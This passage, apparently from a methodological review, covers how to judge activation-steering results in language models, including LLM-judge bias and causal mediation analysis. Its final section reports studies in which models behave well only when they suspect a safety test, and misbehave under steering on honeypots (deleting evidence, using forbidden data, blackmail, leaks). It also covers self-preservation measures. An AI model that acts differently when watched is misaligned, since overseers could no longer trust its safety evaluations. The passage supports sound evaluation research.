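SteerCheck's conclusion would have been different if it had relied on the language model judge's labels instead of the human raters'. According to the human raters, steering DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised the share of correct facts by 17.2 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3.1 when the user was right. According to the judge, steering lowered the share of responses that met all the quality criteria from 92.2% to 85.9%. Those criteria also covered coherence, relevance and repetition, but the human raters found almost no problems of that kind. Luo and colleagues based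 their main conclusions on the human labels and treated the judge's as exploratory. Their calibration figures combine all the responses, so they don't show whether the judge was less accurate on steered text.

### Length and style

Tiwari cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found both LLM judges and people can be swayed by features unrelated to the question. Randomizing the order of the outputs prevents position bias from favoring one condition, but it doesn't prevent bias from length or style, because steering can change both.

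If a judge gives longer answers higher scores, a vector that makes answers longer will appear to improve them. SteerCheck largely avoided this by stopping responses at 64 tokens. Nearly all of them reached the limit, and the average lengths under different conditions differed by at most 1.32 tokens. However, the limit also meant that the judge scored the answers without their endings.

Tiwari uses a statistical check that compares the correlation between judge and human scores before and after controlling for length. Suppose judge and human scores have a correlation of 0.5, while length has a correlation of 0.7 with the judge's scores and 0.6 with the human ones. The correlation controlling for length is

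$$\frac{0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.6^2)}} = 0.14,$$

so most of the apparent agreement would come from a shared link to length. The same adjustment is riskier for estimating a steering effect. If a vector makes a model more honest by making it explain its doubts, the extra length is part of the effect, and controlling for it would remove some of what the researchers want to measure.

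A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini both wrote the examples of each concept and judged the results, which could favor methods trained to imitate those examples. Yang and colleagues instead had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the examples and GPT-4o mini score the concept. Trained steering methods still tended to balance the intended effect and side effects better than untrained ones like the mean difference, so their advantage doesn't seem to depend on using the same model to write and judge.

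A judge may also use characteristic words as a shortcut. When asked about backtracking, it might respond to the word "wait" whether or not the model reconsiders anything. This was a risk for Fang and colleagues, because they first selected features that made such keywords more likely. But one of their comparison methods, which raised the probability of the keywords directly, had an average success rate of only 41% on competition mathematics and 49% on science questions. Their own method reached 76% and 87%, so the judges were probably responding to more than the keywords.

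Researchers can also unintentionally tune an intervention to score well with a particular judge. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose the best feature for each strategy, and GPT-4o was also one of the three judges in the final test. As a check, they repeated the test without GPT-4o. In AxBench, the same judge helped choose the steering strength and scored the final results. Testing on separate instructions guards against choosing a strength that scored well by chance, but not against choosing one that scores well because of how that judge rates outputs.

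### What a win rate can show about cause

When two responses come from the same model and prompt under the same settings, and only one was generated with a vector added, the judge's preferences can show whether the vector had an effect. If the order was random and the judge was blind, a win rate reliably above 50% is causal evidence that the vector changed the text in a way that affected the judge's answer. The win rate alone doesn't show that the concept the vector is named for caused the effect.

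In *Don't Ask*, the judge answered only the question that matched the direction. Text steered toward happiness may also sound more interested, and a judge asked about interest might have picked it just as often. The four directions overlapped in some models, with cosine similarities between −0.45 and 0.54. Martorell and Bianchi could test for this by asking the judge all four questions about every pair. If each direction mainly affected the answer to its own question, that would be evidence that the effects are specific.

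Comparing steered text with text steered by a random vector of matched strength is a harder test than comparing it with unsteered text, because the judge can't pick the winner just by noticing which text was disturbed. In SteerCheck's exploratory labels for Qwen3-14B, for example, 77.3% of responses steered with the real direction met the quality criteria, which was lower than the median of 81.2% for control directions. The judge had failed its validation, so this result is only a reason to investigate further.

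A judged result is also more convincing when an outcome that needs no judge supports it. Fang and colleagues tested whether changing a model's reasoning strategy could correct solutions that were going wrong, and accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. The judges' preferences can't explain that gain, because the answers were either right or wrong. The gain could still come from giving the model another chance to think, which a random feature of matched strength would also provide.

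## Splitting an effect into the paths that carry it

When Fang and colleagues steered a model's reasoning strategy, its accuracy may have improved because of the new strategy or just because the model reasoned for longer. Researchers use causal mediation analysis to separate such paths. They pick a variable that may carry the effect, called the mediator, and measure how much of the effect passes through it and how much does not.

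### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). One of its examples is a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

In a steering experiment, let $M_0$ be the mediator's value without steering and $M_1$ its value with steering. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the outcome when steering is off ($x=0$) or on ($x=1$) and the mediator has the value $m$. The three effects are averages over prompts:

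$$\text{total} = E[Y(1, M_1)] - E[Y(0, M_0)]$$

$$\text{natural direct} = E[Y(1, M_0)] - E[Y(0, M_0)]$$

$$\text{natural indirect} = E[Y(0, M_1)] - E[Y(0, M_0)]$$

The direct effect is the effect of steering when the mediator keeps the value it had without steering, and the indirect effect is the effect of changing only the mediator. "Natural" means that each prompt, or patient in a medical study, keeps its own value of the mediator. In a controlled direct effect, the researcher sets the mediator to the same value for every case, such as two aspirin a day. Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

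Natural effects are hard to measure in people. A doctor who wants to know how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated has to treat the patient, and then can't observe that patient as untreated. Pearl therefore needed extra assumptions to estimate these effects from ordinary trials. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models. Researchers avoid the problem there by running the same prompt under both conditions.

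### Measuring the paths with four runs

Suppose a team steers a model at layer 20 and wants to know how much of the effect passes through an honesty direction $v$ at layer 30. The mediator is the activation's component along that direction, $m = v \cdot h$. The first two runs record its values and the other two exchange them:

1. Run the prompt without steering and record $M_0$.
2. Run it with steering and record $M_1$.
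3. Run it with steering, but set the component at layer 30 back to $M_0$.
4. Run it without steering, but set the component to $M_1$.

To set the component to a value $m$, the team replaces $h$ with $h + (m - v \cdot h)v$, which leaves the rest of the activation alone. Suppose the four runs give these rates of honest answers:

| | Mediator at its unsteered value | Mediator at its steered value |
|---|---|---|
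| Steering off | 20% | 30% |
| Steering on | 42% | 50% |

The total effect is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. The direct effect is 42 − 20 = 22 points and the indirect effect is 30 − 20 = 10 points, which add up to 32.

The extra 2 points come from prompts that either change can fix. With 100 prompts, 20 might become honest only through the direct route, 8 only through the mediator, and 2 through either one. Steering fixes 30 prompts, but the 2 that either route can fix count toward both effects. The averages would be the same if 7 prompts responded to either change and 5 needed both. The team can tell which is true because it ran every prompt under all four conditions.

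Pearl showed that the total effect equals the indirect effect of switching steering on minus the direct effect of switching it off. The indirect effect here is 10 points. Switching steering off while the mediator keeps its steered value lowers the rate from 50% to 30%, a direct effect of −20 points, so the total is 10 − (−20) = 30 points. We can also get the total by adding the 22-point direct effect of switching steering on to the 8 points that the mediator contributes once steering is on. The mediator's share of the total is therefore 33% if we change it first and 27% if we change it last. In a linear system the two shares are equal.

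The direct and indirect effects can also add up to much less than the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If we withhold aspirin, the drug does nothing. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug works when the patient also takes aspirin. An indirect effect near zero therefore doesn't prove that the mediator is irrelevant.

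The result also depends on how narrow the mediator is. If the team chose the whole activation at layer 30, for every token, the entire effect would pass through it regardless of what the steering vector represents. The method works best when the outcome is a single word, because once two runs have written different words, their tokens no longer match and it is unclear which value to insert where. Researchers can instead treat the written text as a mediator. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues did this in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) and found that a model's written remarks about being tested accounted for only 4–10% of a fall in refusals.

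### Neurons and attention heads as mediators

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 by changing the prompt. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 31.5/2.4, or 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1 = 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it has with "man" in the prompt.

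They did the same with attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The sum of the direct and indirect effects was close to the total effect. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The heads also worked mostly independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect in every version of the model.

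Neurons were very different. In the small model, the separate indirect effects of all the neurons summed to 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Some of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If 20 neurons each raise the ratio by 25%, their separate effects sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by $1.25^{20} \approx 87$, an effect of 86. Vig and colleagues report similar findings with other measures, so the use of ratios may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would have concluded that neurons carry almost none of the effect.

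It is less clear that these neurons carry bias. "Man" explicitly specifies the person's gender, so a neuron that passes this information on may only represent the meaning of the word, and may not be one of the neurons that cause the model to associate nurses with women.

### Mediation by regression

Most mediation studies outside computer science never set the mediator. Researchers measure it and estimate the paths statistically, an approach that Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, trace to a paper by Baron and Kenny with nearly 125,000 citations. For a treatment $X$, a mediator $M$ and an outcome $Y$, leaving out constants and error terms, the researchers fit three equations:

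$$M = aX, \qquad Y = c'X + bM, \qquad Y = cX.$$

The total effect is $c$, the direct effect is $c'$, and the indirect effect is the product $ab$. If a unit of steering raises confidence by $a = 0.2$, and a unit of confidence raises the outcome by $b = 3$, then a unit of steering raises the outcome by 0.6 through its effect on confidence. In linear regression, $c = c' + ab$ exactly.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used this approach to test whether a model's confidence determines when it declines to answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers, numbered 1 to 4, and told it to choose 5 if none seemed clearly correct. They measured confidence in an option as the probability the model gave to that option's number, after temperature scaling, which adjusts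 probabilities to match accuracy more closely.

To build the steering vector, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and computed a margin for each, which was the model's confidence in the best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The vector was the difference between the mean activations on 25 high-margin questions and 25 low-margin ones. Average confidence in the best answer was 0.64 in the high-margin group and 0.29 in the low-margin group, while average confidence in abstaining was 0.12 and 0.27, respectively. They scaled the vector to 3% of the typical activation's length, multiplied it by factors from 0.5 to 2, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations on 500 other questions.

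Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because the effect reversed with the vector's sign.

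To find out how the vector worked, Kumaran and colleagues defined two mediators. The first, $M_1$, is the change in confidence in the best answer minus the change in confidence in abstaining, compared with the same question without steering. The second, $M_2$, is meant to capture a change in policy, which is how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. They fitted one curve for the probability of abstaining given the confidence in the best answer without steering, and another with steering. $M_2$ is the difference between the two curves at the confidence observed on that question. With $X$ as the signed steering strength, the equations were

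$$M_1 = a_1X, \qquad M_2 = a_2X,$$

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{abstain}) = c'X + b_1M_1 + b_2M_2, \qquad \text{logit}\,P(\text{abstain}) = cX,$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Path | Estimates | Effect | Divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through confidence | $a_1 = 0.11$, $b_1 = -5.15$ | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through policy | $a_2 = -0.0038$, $b_2 = 56.6$ | −0.22 | 26.2% |
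| Direct | $c'$ | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total | $c$ | −0.82 | |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the vector works mainly by moving confidence from abstaining to the answers and that the two mediators account for 93.3% of the effect.

### A mediator that contains the choice

The model in this experiment always gave the option with the highest probability, and the rescaling doesn't change which option that is. Let $d$ be the margin on a question without steering. With steering, the margin is $d + M_1$ by the definition of $M_1$, so the model abstains when

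$$d + M_1 < 0.$$

So $M_1$ is a restatement of how steering changed the choice. Any vector that changes whether the model abstains must do so by changing $M_1$, even if the vector is unrelated to confidence.

Suppose the best answer to a question has a probability of 0.30, the other three answers share 0.35, and abstaining also has 0.35. The model abstains. A vector then halves the weight on abstaining, but only because it makes the model less likely to write the digit 5, the label for that option. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the best answer has 0.36 and abstaining has 0.21. The model now answers, and $M_1$ is 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20. In the regression this would look like a shift in confidence, although the probabilities of the four answers relative to one another haven't changed.

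The vector may act on the digit 5 rather than on abstention. Kumaran and colleagues balanced options 1 to 4 between the groups they used to build the vector, but 5 always meant abstaining, and its probability was more than twice as high in the low-margin group. Changing the number for abstention from question to question would test this, as reassigning the letters did for judgments of taboo and expected behavior.

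We can also check the regression against a known answer. If researchers held all five probabilities at their unsteered values, the model would make its unsteered choice every time. The true direct effect is therefore zero, and 100% of the effect passes through the probabilities. The regression gave a direct effect of −0.32. One likely reason is that the equation leaves out $d$, so it doesn't distinguish questions close to abstention from those far from it. It also fits a smooth curve to a sharp threshold.

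The policy path has a similar problem. The model always picked the option with the highest of the five probabilities, so its rule for choosing never changed. $M_2$ can still differ from zero because it depends only on the confidence in the best answer. If steering makes abstaining less probable, the model will abstain less often at the same confidence in its best answer, which looks like a new policy. But the same drop in the probability of abstaining also raises $M_1$. Kumaran and colleagues also fitted the curves behind $M_2$ to the abstentions, so $M_2$ is partly based on the outcome it is meant to explain.

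Another of their experiments gives a reason to avoid this kind of mediator. They told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. Confidence measured in that same run correlated with abstention at −0.91, while the threshold correlated at only 0.11. They concluded that this confidence was "post-decisional", meaning it already reflected the decision. They analyzed that experiment using confidence from a separate run with no option to abstain. In the steering experiment, however, $M_1$ comes from the run in which the model makes its choice.

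The steering result still holds. A vector built from 50 questions controlled abstention on 500 others, and it worked best at layer 31, well before the output. But the 67.1% is not enough to establish that the vector changed how sure the model was of its answers. A better test would apply the same vector to questions without an option to abstain. If the probability of the best answer still rose, the vector would be changing confidence separately from the choice to abstain.

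### Parts that add up to more than the whole

The three effects in the table sum to −1.09, a third larger in magnitude than the total effect of −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues note that the logit scale causes such mismatches, but they still consider the relative contributions interpretable.

The cause is a peculiarity of logistic regression. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and steering toward low confidence multiplies the odds of abstaining by 9 in both groups. The abstention rate rises from 10% to 50% on easy questions and from 50% to 90% on hard ones. Overall it rises from 30% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by only 5.4. The coefficient for steering is therefore $\log 5.4 = 1.69$ in a regression without difficulty and $\log 9 = 2.20$ in one that includes it. Steering doesn't change how hard a question is, so difficulty doesn't mediate the effect, but adding it to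 the regression still raises the coefficient by 30%.

The same happens when researchers add a mediator that predicts the outcome well. The paths $b$ and $c'$ then come from an equation with a larger scale than the one for $c$, so dividing $ab$ by $c$ inflates the share. Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues compared several formulas on simulated data with a known true share (*Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis*, 2019). They recommend $ab/(ab + c')$, which takes both paths from the same equation. For the Gemma figures, this gives about 50% for confidence, 20% for policy and 29% for the direct path. Rijnhart and colleagues studied models with one mediator, so extending their formula to two is an approximation.

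With this formula, confidence is still the largest of the three paths, but the figure for the two mediators together falls from 93.3% to about 71%. The product $ab$ also has a clear causal meaning only if the outcome is rare (10% or less), but abstention reached 66.5%. For common outcomes, *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, a guide for epidemiologists, reports that the usual formulas will probably give different results and may all be biased. The four-run method avoids this problem because its effects are differences between observed rates.

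### Confounders and noisy measurements

As with a surrogate endpoint, another factor may influence both the mediator and the outcome, even though researchers choose the steering strength. Steering may also change that factor.

Suppose that willingness to answer is what determines a model's behavior, and confidence only follows along. Each unit of steering raises willingness by 1, and willingness also varies between questions with a variance of 1. Confidence equals willingness plus unrelated variation, also with a variance of 1. The outcome equals willingness:

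$$W = X + e, \qquad M = W + n, \qquad Y = W.$$

A regression gives $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c' = 0.5$, so it attributes half of the effect to confidence, even though confidence has no effect.

Suppose instead that $W$ is the model's confidence, which carries the entire effect, and $M$ is a probe's noisy reading of it. The equations are the same, so the data and the regression are too, and the regression again attributes half the effect to confidence. That estimate is too low because random error in measuring a mediator generally makes its share look too small, as *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* also describes. The researchers can't tell from the regression alone whether the true share is 0% or 100%.

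Kumaran and colleagues controlled for question difficulty, first using GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs and then Gemma's own. The share of the effect carried by confidence was 71.0% with the first measure and 70.5% with the second, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the result. Because difficulty is a fixed property of the question, the control can't rule out something that steering itself changes, such as caution or a preference for a digit.

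Measurement error is also likely. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from probabilities and also asked four models to state their confidence in words. The two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both measures capture part of a richer internal state. Error of this kind would lower the share of the effect attributed to confidence, while the overlap between $M_1$ and the choice would raise it, and the data don't show which matters more.

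### What setting the mediator would add

Setting the mediator directly removes confounding, because its value no longer depends on anything else in the network. In the willingness example, inserting a higher value of confidence would change the outcome if confidence helps cause it, but not if confidence merely changes along with willingness.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) did this in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, using prompts that presented a false claim either as certain or as a rumor. They swapped the activations' component along an "authority" direction between the two versions and report that this closed 68%, 56% and 30% of the difference in behavior in three models, while random directions closed almost none. These percentages add together the swap's effects on the two versions, so a direction that carried the whole effect would score 200%. The average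 indirect effect was half as large, at 34%, 28% and 15% of the total.

For Gemma, researchers would need a mediator between the edit and the output, because holding the final probabilities constant also holds the choice constant. They could find a confidence direction at a later layer, using questions without an option to abstain, then steer at layer 31 while holding the component along that direction at its unsteered value. If steering alone cuts abstention from 28% to 7%, but only to 25% with the component held, the direct effect is 3 of the 21 points. If abstention still falls to 10% with the component held, the direct effect is 18 points.

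Holding the component fixed would also block anything else it represents, so the team would have to show that the direction tracks confidence on new questions and that holding other components of similar size fixed doesn't also block the effect. The edit combines a value from one run with activations from another, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. This is less of a concern with a small edit to one component than with replacing a whole layer, but the small edit may miss part of the concept.

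## A hard case: suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Researchers who test a model's safety before release have a practical reason to separate the paths by which steering changes its behavior. They give the model harmful requests and staged temptations, and want the results to predict what it will do in ordinary use. But a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and some try to suppress it by steering.

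Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and evaluators can count these statements. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. But counting statements misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity pointed to private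 suspicion of a test in about 29% of audit transcripts.

### The inference and its rival

Suppose a model never misbehaves in a set of tests and often writes that it is being tested. Researchers steer against a direction for evaluation awareness. The model then writes this less often and starts to misbehave, so the researchers conclude that awareness had been preventing the misbehavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, interprets Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way.

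But steering may also weaken refusal or ethical restraint directly. Let $a$ and $r$ be perpendicular unit directions for awareness and refusal, and let the steering vector be $v = 0.98a + 0.2r$. Subtracting $10v$ lowers the awareness component by 9.8 and the refusal component by 2. If the refusal component was only 1 above the threshold for refusal, the model will now comply, even if awareness does not affect its refusals.

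Random directions can't reveal this problem, because they are almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. The overlap is a realistic worry. Feng and colleagues cite work in which steering vectors for various properties changed how often jailbreaks succeeded because the vectors overlapped with a refusal direction.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a test on 100 honeypots, which are invented situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct while logging is off. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in over 80% of the honeypots and misbehaved in none.

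Anthropic then steered against 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences in activations between two prompts, such as one stating that the scenario is fictional and one stating that it is real. Steering against any of them made the model voice suspicion less often. The most effective raised the misbehavior rate to 8–9%, while most produced rates of 1–5% or zero. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without steering. Ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced voiced suspicion less and produced no misbehavior.

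If each random feature ran on all 100 honeypots, there were about 1,000 control attempts without misbehavior, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation for a rate of 8–9%. The evidence on individual directions is weaker, because one or two failures in 100 could easily be chance, and with ten controls, SteerCheck's counting method can't give any single direction a p-value below 1/11. The four prompt-based vectors also had different lengths from the random features, and Anthropic tuned the strengths by hand to get large effects without making the text incoherent.

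On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 always voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and steering raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent. On a test involving financial crimes, it voiced suspicion only 10% of the time, and none of the steering directions made it misbehave. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4.

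In longer simulated conversations, steering against the feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" led the model to train on user data marked "do not use". The model wrote that this violated the stated policy but did it anyway. It might have done so because it no longer suspected a test, or because the steering weakened its ethical restraint. Anthropic acknowledges that its steering directions may represent alignment as well as awareness of being tested. It considers this less likely because the prompts don't mention good or bad behavior and the features don't appear to encode ethics. The features' labels are weak evidence that they don't encode ethics, since a feature for suspicious content could also help a model notice fraud.

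Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It found modest increases in certain forms of misbehavior in Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card.

In a replication on the open model GLM-5, a team at the UK AI Security Institute added a stricter control, using steering vectors built from unrelated pairs of prompts, such as prompts about where a book is placed. According to Smith's news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, these vectors changed the model's rate of blackmail as much as the vectors for suppressing awareness did. A change in GLM-5's blackmail rate under steering is therefore not evidence that awareness had been preventing blackmail.

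### Models with a known test-only habit

Researchers usually don't know how a model would behave if it didn't recognize a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026), Hua, Qin and colleagues therefore trained a model to behave differently in tests and in real use. They first trained it on documents stating that it writes type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a variable holds) in its Python code during tests but not in real use, and that a certain cue always means a test. They then trained it to write type hints in tests. Steering the model against awareness of being tested made it act as if it were in real use, even when the cue was present.

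Refusal can't easily explain this result, because type hints have nothing to do with harm. The vector can't have encoded the new habit either, because the researchers built it from the model before the extra training. But they deliberately linked the habit to testing during that training. The experiment therefore shows that steering can suppress awareness of being tested when a behavior depends on that awareness, but it doesn't establish whether an ordinary model's good behavior depends on it.

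Donnelly and colleagues trained another such model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. A system prompt stating that the conversation was an evaluation raised the share of answers containing the symbol from 5.0% to 94.3% on a set of harmful requests and from 14.8% to 62.1% on real user conversations.

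They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten linear probes and two other kinds of method. None was reliable, including the probe that used a direction from Hua and colleagues, which was the most effective direction for steering this model. A fall in a probe's score is therefore weak evidence that awareness has fallen. However, without the prompt about an evaluation, the symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from the MMLU benchmark but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests. Because the symbol mainly marks exam-style questions, the failure to predict it is weaker evidence about whether probes can detect recognition of a safety test.

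### Neurons that affect both awareness and refusal

Feng and colleagues tried to measure how much of the effect on refusals comes from awareness. They studied neurons, the individual units inside each MLP layer. Each neuron's value multiplies a fixed vector, and the layer adds the result to the activation. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3, they compared neurons' values in sentences that voiced suspicion of a test with their values in the rest of the same reasoning. They ranked each model's 1.77 million neurons by the size of this difference, measured in standard deviations.

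Next, they fixed the top 5,000 neurons, under 0.3% of the total, at their average values from the other sentences. The share of answers in which models voiced suspicion of a test fell from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Fixing 5,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had little effect. Accuracy in science, mathematics and instruction following showed no large decline, although each test used at most 100 questions and two random seeds.

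Fixing 10,000 neurons in QwQ also lowered its refusal rate on 440 unsafe requests from 59.7% to 54.0%. The change could have done this partly by removing the written statements, partly by reducing awareness that the model didn't write down, and partly by affecting refusal directly.

To isolate the direct effect on refusal, the researchers removed the layer's refusal direction only from the change that fixing the neurons makes to the layer's output, which leaves the output's refusal component as it was. With this correction, the model still rarely voiced suspicion, but its refusal rate recovered to 57.3%. The refusal component therefore accounted for 3.3 points of the 5.7-point drop. The researchers split the rest by whether the original answer had voiced suspicion.

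| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Written statements | Unwritten awareness and other changes | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The parentheses give 95% intervals. With 5,000 neurons, the intervals are too wide to conclude much about the shares. The share for written statements is small partly because only 108 of the 1,320 original answers contained any. It could be larger on a benchmark where half the answers contain such statements.

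A separate comparison also suggests that the statements aren't the main cause. Among 1,208 answers with no stated suspicion either before or after the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

It is harder to tell how much unwritten awareness contributed. The researchers built a probe that distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC of 0.814. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98 before the model had written anything, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so general disturbance could explain about half of the drop. The 39–47% in the table is an upper limit on the contribution of unwritten awareness, because it also includes the effects of any other internal changes on refusals.

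The refusal component can also be interpreted in two ways. A neuron that becomes active when the model suspects a test and then pushes toward refusal might be how awareness causes refusals, in which case its effect counts as part of awareness's effect. But if the neuron responds to harmful requests in general, holding its activation fixed removes restraint that would also operate in real use. The researchers selected the neurons using only harmful requests, so they can't distinguish these cases. Measuring the same neurons on harmless exam questions would help, because there the model may suspect a test but has nothing to refuse.

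Feng and colleagues also steered QwQ with the direction from Hua and colleagues. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require tools, refusals fell from 31.0% to 23.1%, but the share of answers in which the model voiced suspicion fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%. Fixing 10,000 neurons led to a similar refusal rate, 22.3%, but the model voiced suspicion in only 1.5% of answers. Fixing 1,000 neurons made the model voice suspicion much less often but barely changed its refusal rate. How often a model voices suspicion therefore poorly predicts how much an intervention will change its refusals.

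### Different kinds of suspicion

A model sometimes writes that a user may be testing its abilities or its safety, and it behaves differently in the two cases. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) used Qwen3-32B to generate 500 answers to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made the model say it might be being tested. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

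Steering toward awareness changed the content of answers that voiced suspicion of being tested. The share of these answers mentioning only safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, while the share mentioning only abilities rose from 28.9% to 57.0%. This shift matters for refusals, but an overall rate of awareness doesn't show it.

Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into reasoning that had none. Refusal rates differed by 21.9 percentage points between a sentence about testing the model's ability to refuse and one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. The sentence about refusing produced more refusals according to the paper's discussion, but fewer according to its results section. Either way, the words affected the behavior. This is compatible with the small share that written statements had in QwQ, because a sentence can have a strong effect when researchers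 insert it everywhere and still explain little when models seldom write it.

The effects also differ between models. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), found that steering awareness changed safety behavior by different amounts and in different directions. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed a measure of self-preservation, while steering toward awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The small effect of suppression isn't surprising, since words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of unsteered answers.

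### Directions for motives and graders

Some researchers suspect that models behave well in tests because they are scheming, that is, hiding their own goals. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that models may instead be trying to please the researchers. The team steered GPT-OSS-20B with sparse autoencoder features related to each motive. The scheming features covered topics such as getting caught and protecting goals, while the sycophancy features covered topics such as evaluators' wishes and ratings.

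Baek and colleagues told the model to write type hints if it suspected an evaluation, then measured how well it distinguished text in the style of AI researchers from ordinary writing. Both sets of features improved this measure by about the same amount, so an increase in awareness doesn't indicate which motive the steering strengthened. The experiment also runs in the opposite direction from suppression. It changes features named after motives and measures awareness, so it can't show how awareness affects behavior. Baek and colleagues say their results don't rule out scheming.

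A forum study of Qwen3.6-27B illustrates how much the interpretation of a steering result depends on the control. The researchers built a direction from prompts saying that a script would check the answer and prompts saying that a person would rate it. In a follow-up test at moderate strength, the model took a lethal action in 14% of runs when steered toward the human grader and 84% when steered toward the script. Steering with a random Gaussian vector of the same length produced rates of 54% in one direction and 36% in the other.

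In a scenario about leaking company information, the grader direction moved the rate of misbehavior from 34% to 92% (58 points), and the random vector moved it from 94% to 48% (46 points). One random vector isn't enough to show what is typical, but it shows that a direction doesn't have to be meaningful to change misbehavior a lot. The original prompts also differed in what the grader rewarded, such as a correct answer or overall quality. Both kinds of prompt announced some form of grading, so the grader direction doesn't represent the difference between being tested and not being tested.

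### Is awareness the cause?

There is evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behavior. Steering removed a habit that researchers had tied to tests, and inserting sentences about testing changed refusals. This doesn't show that awareness explains all the misbehavior that appears under steering. For QwQ, written and unwritten awareness together account for at most about half of the fall in refusals, unless the refusal component is itself part of how awareness works. This estimate comes from one model and one benchmark, so it can't be applied to Claude.

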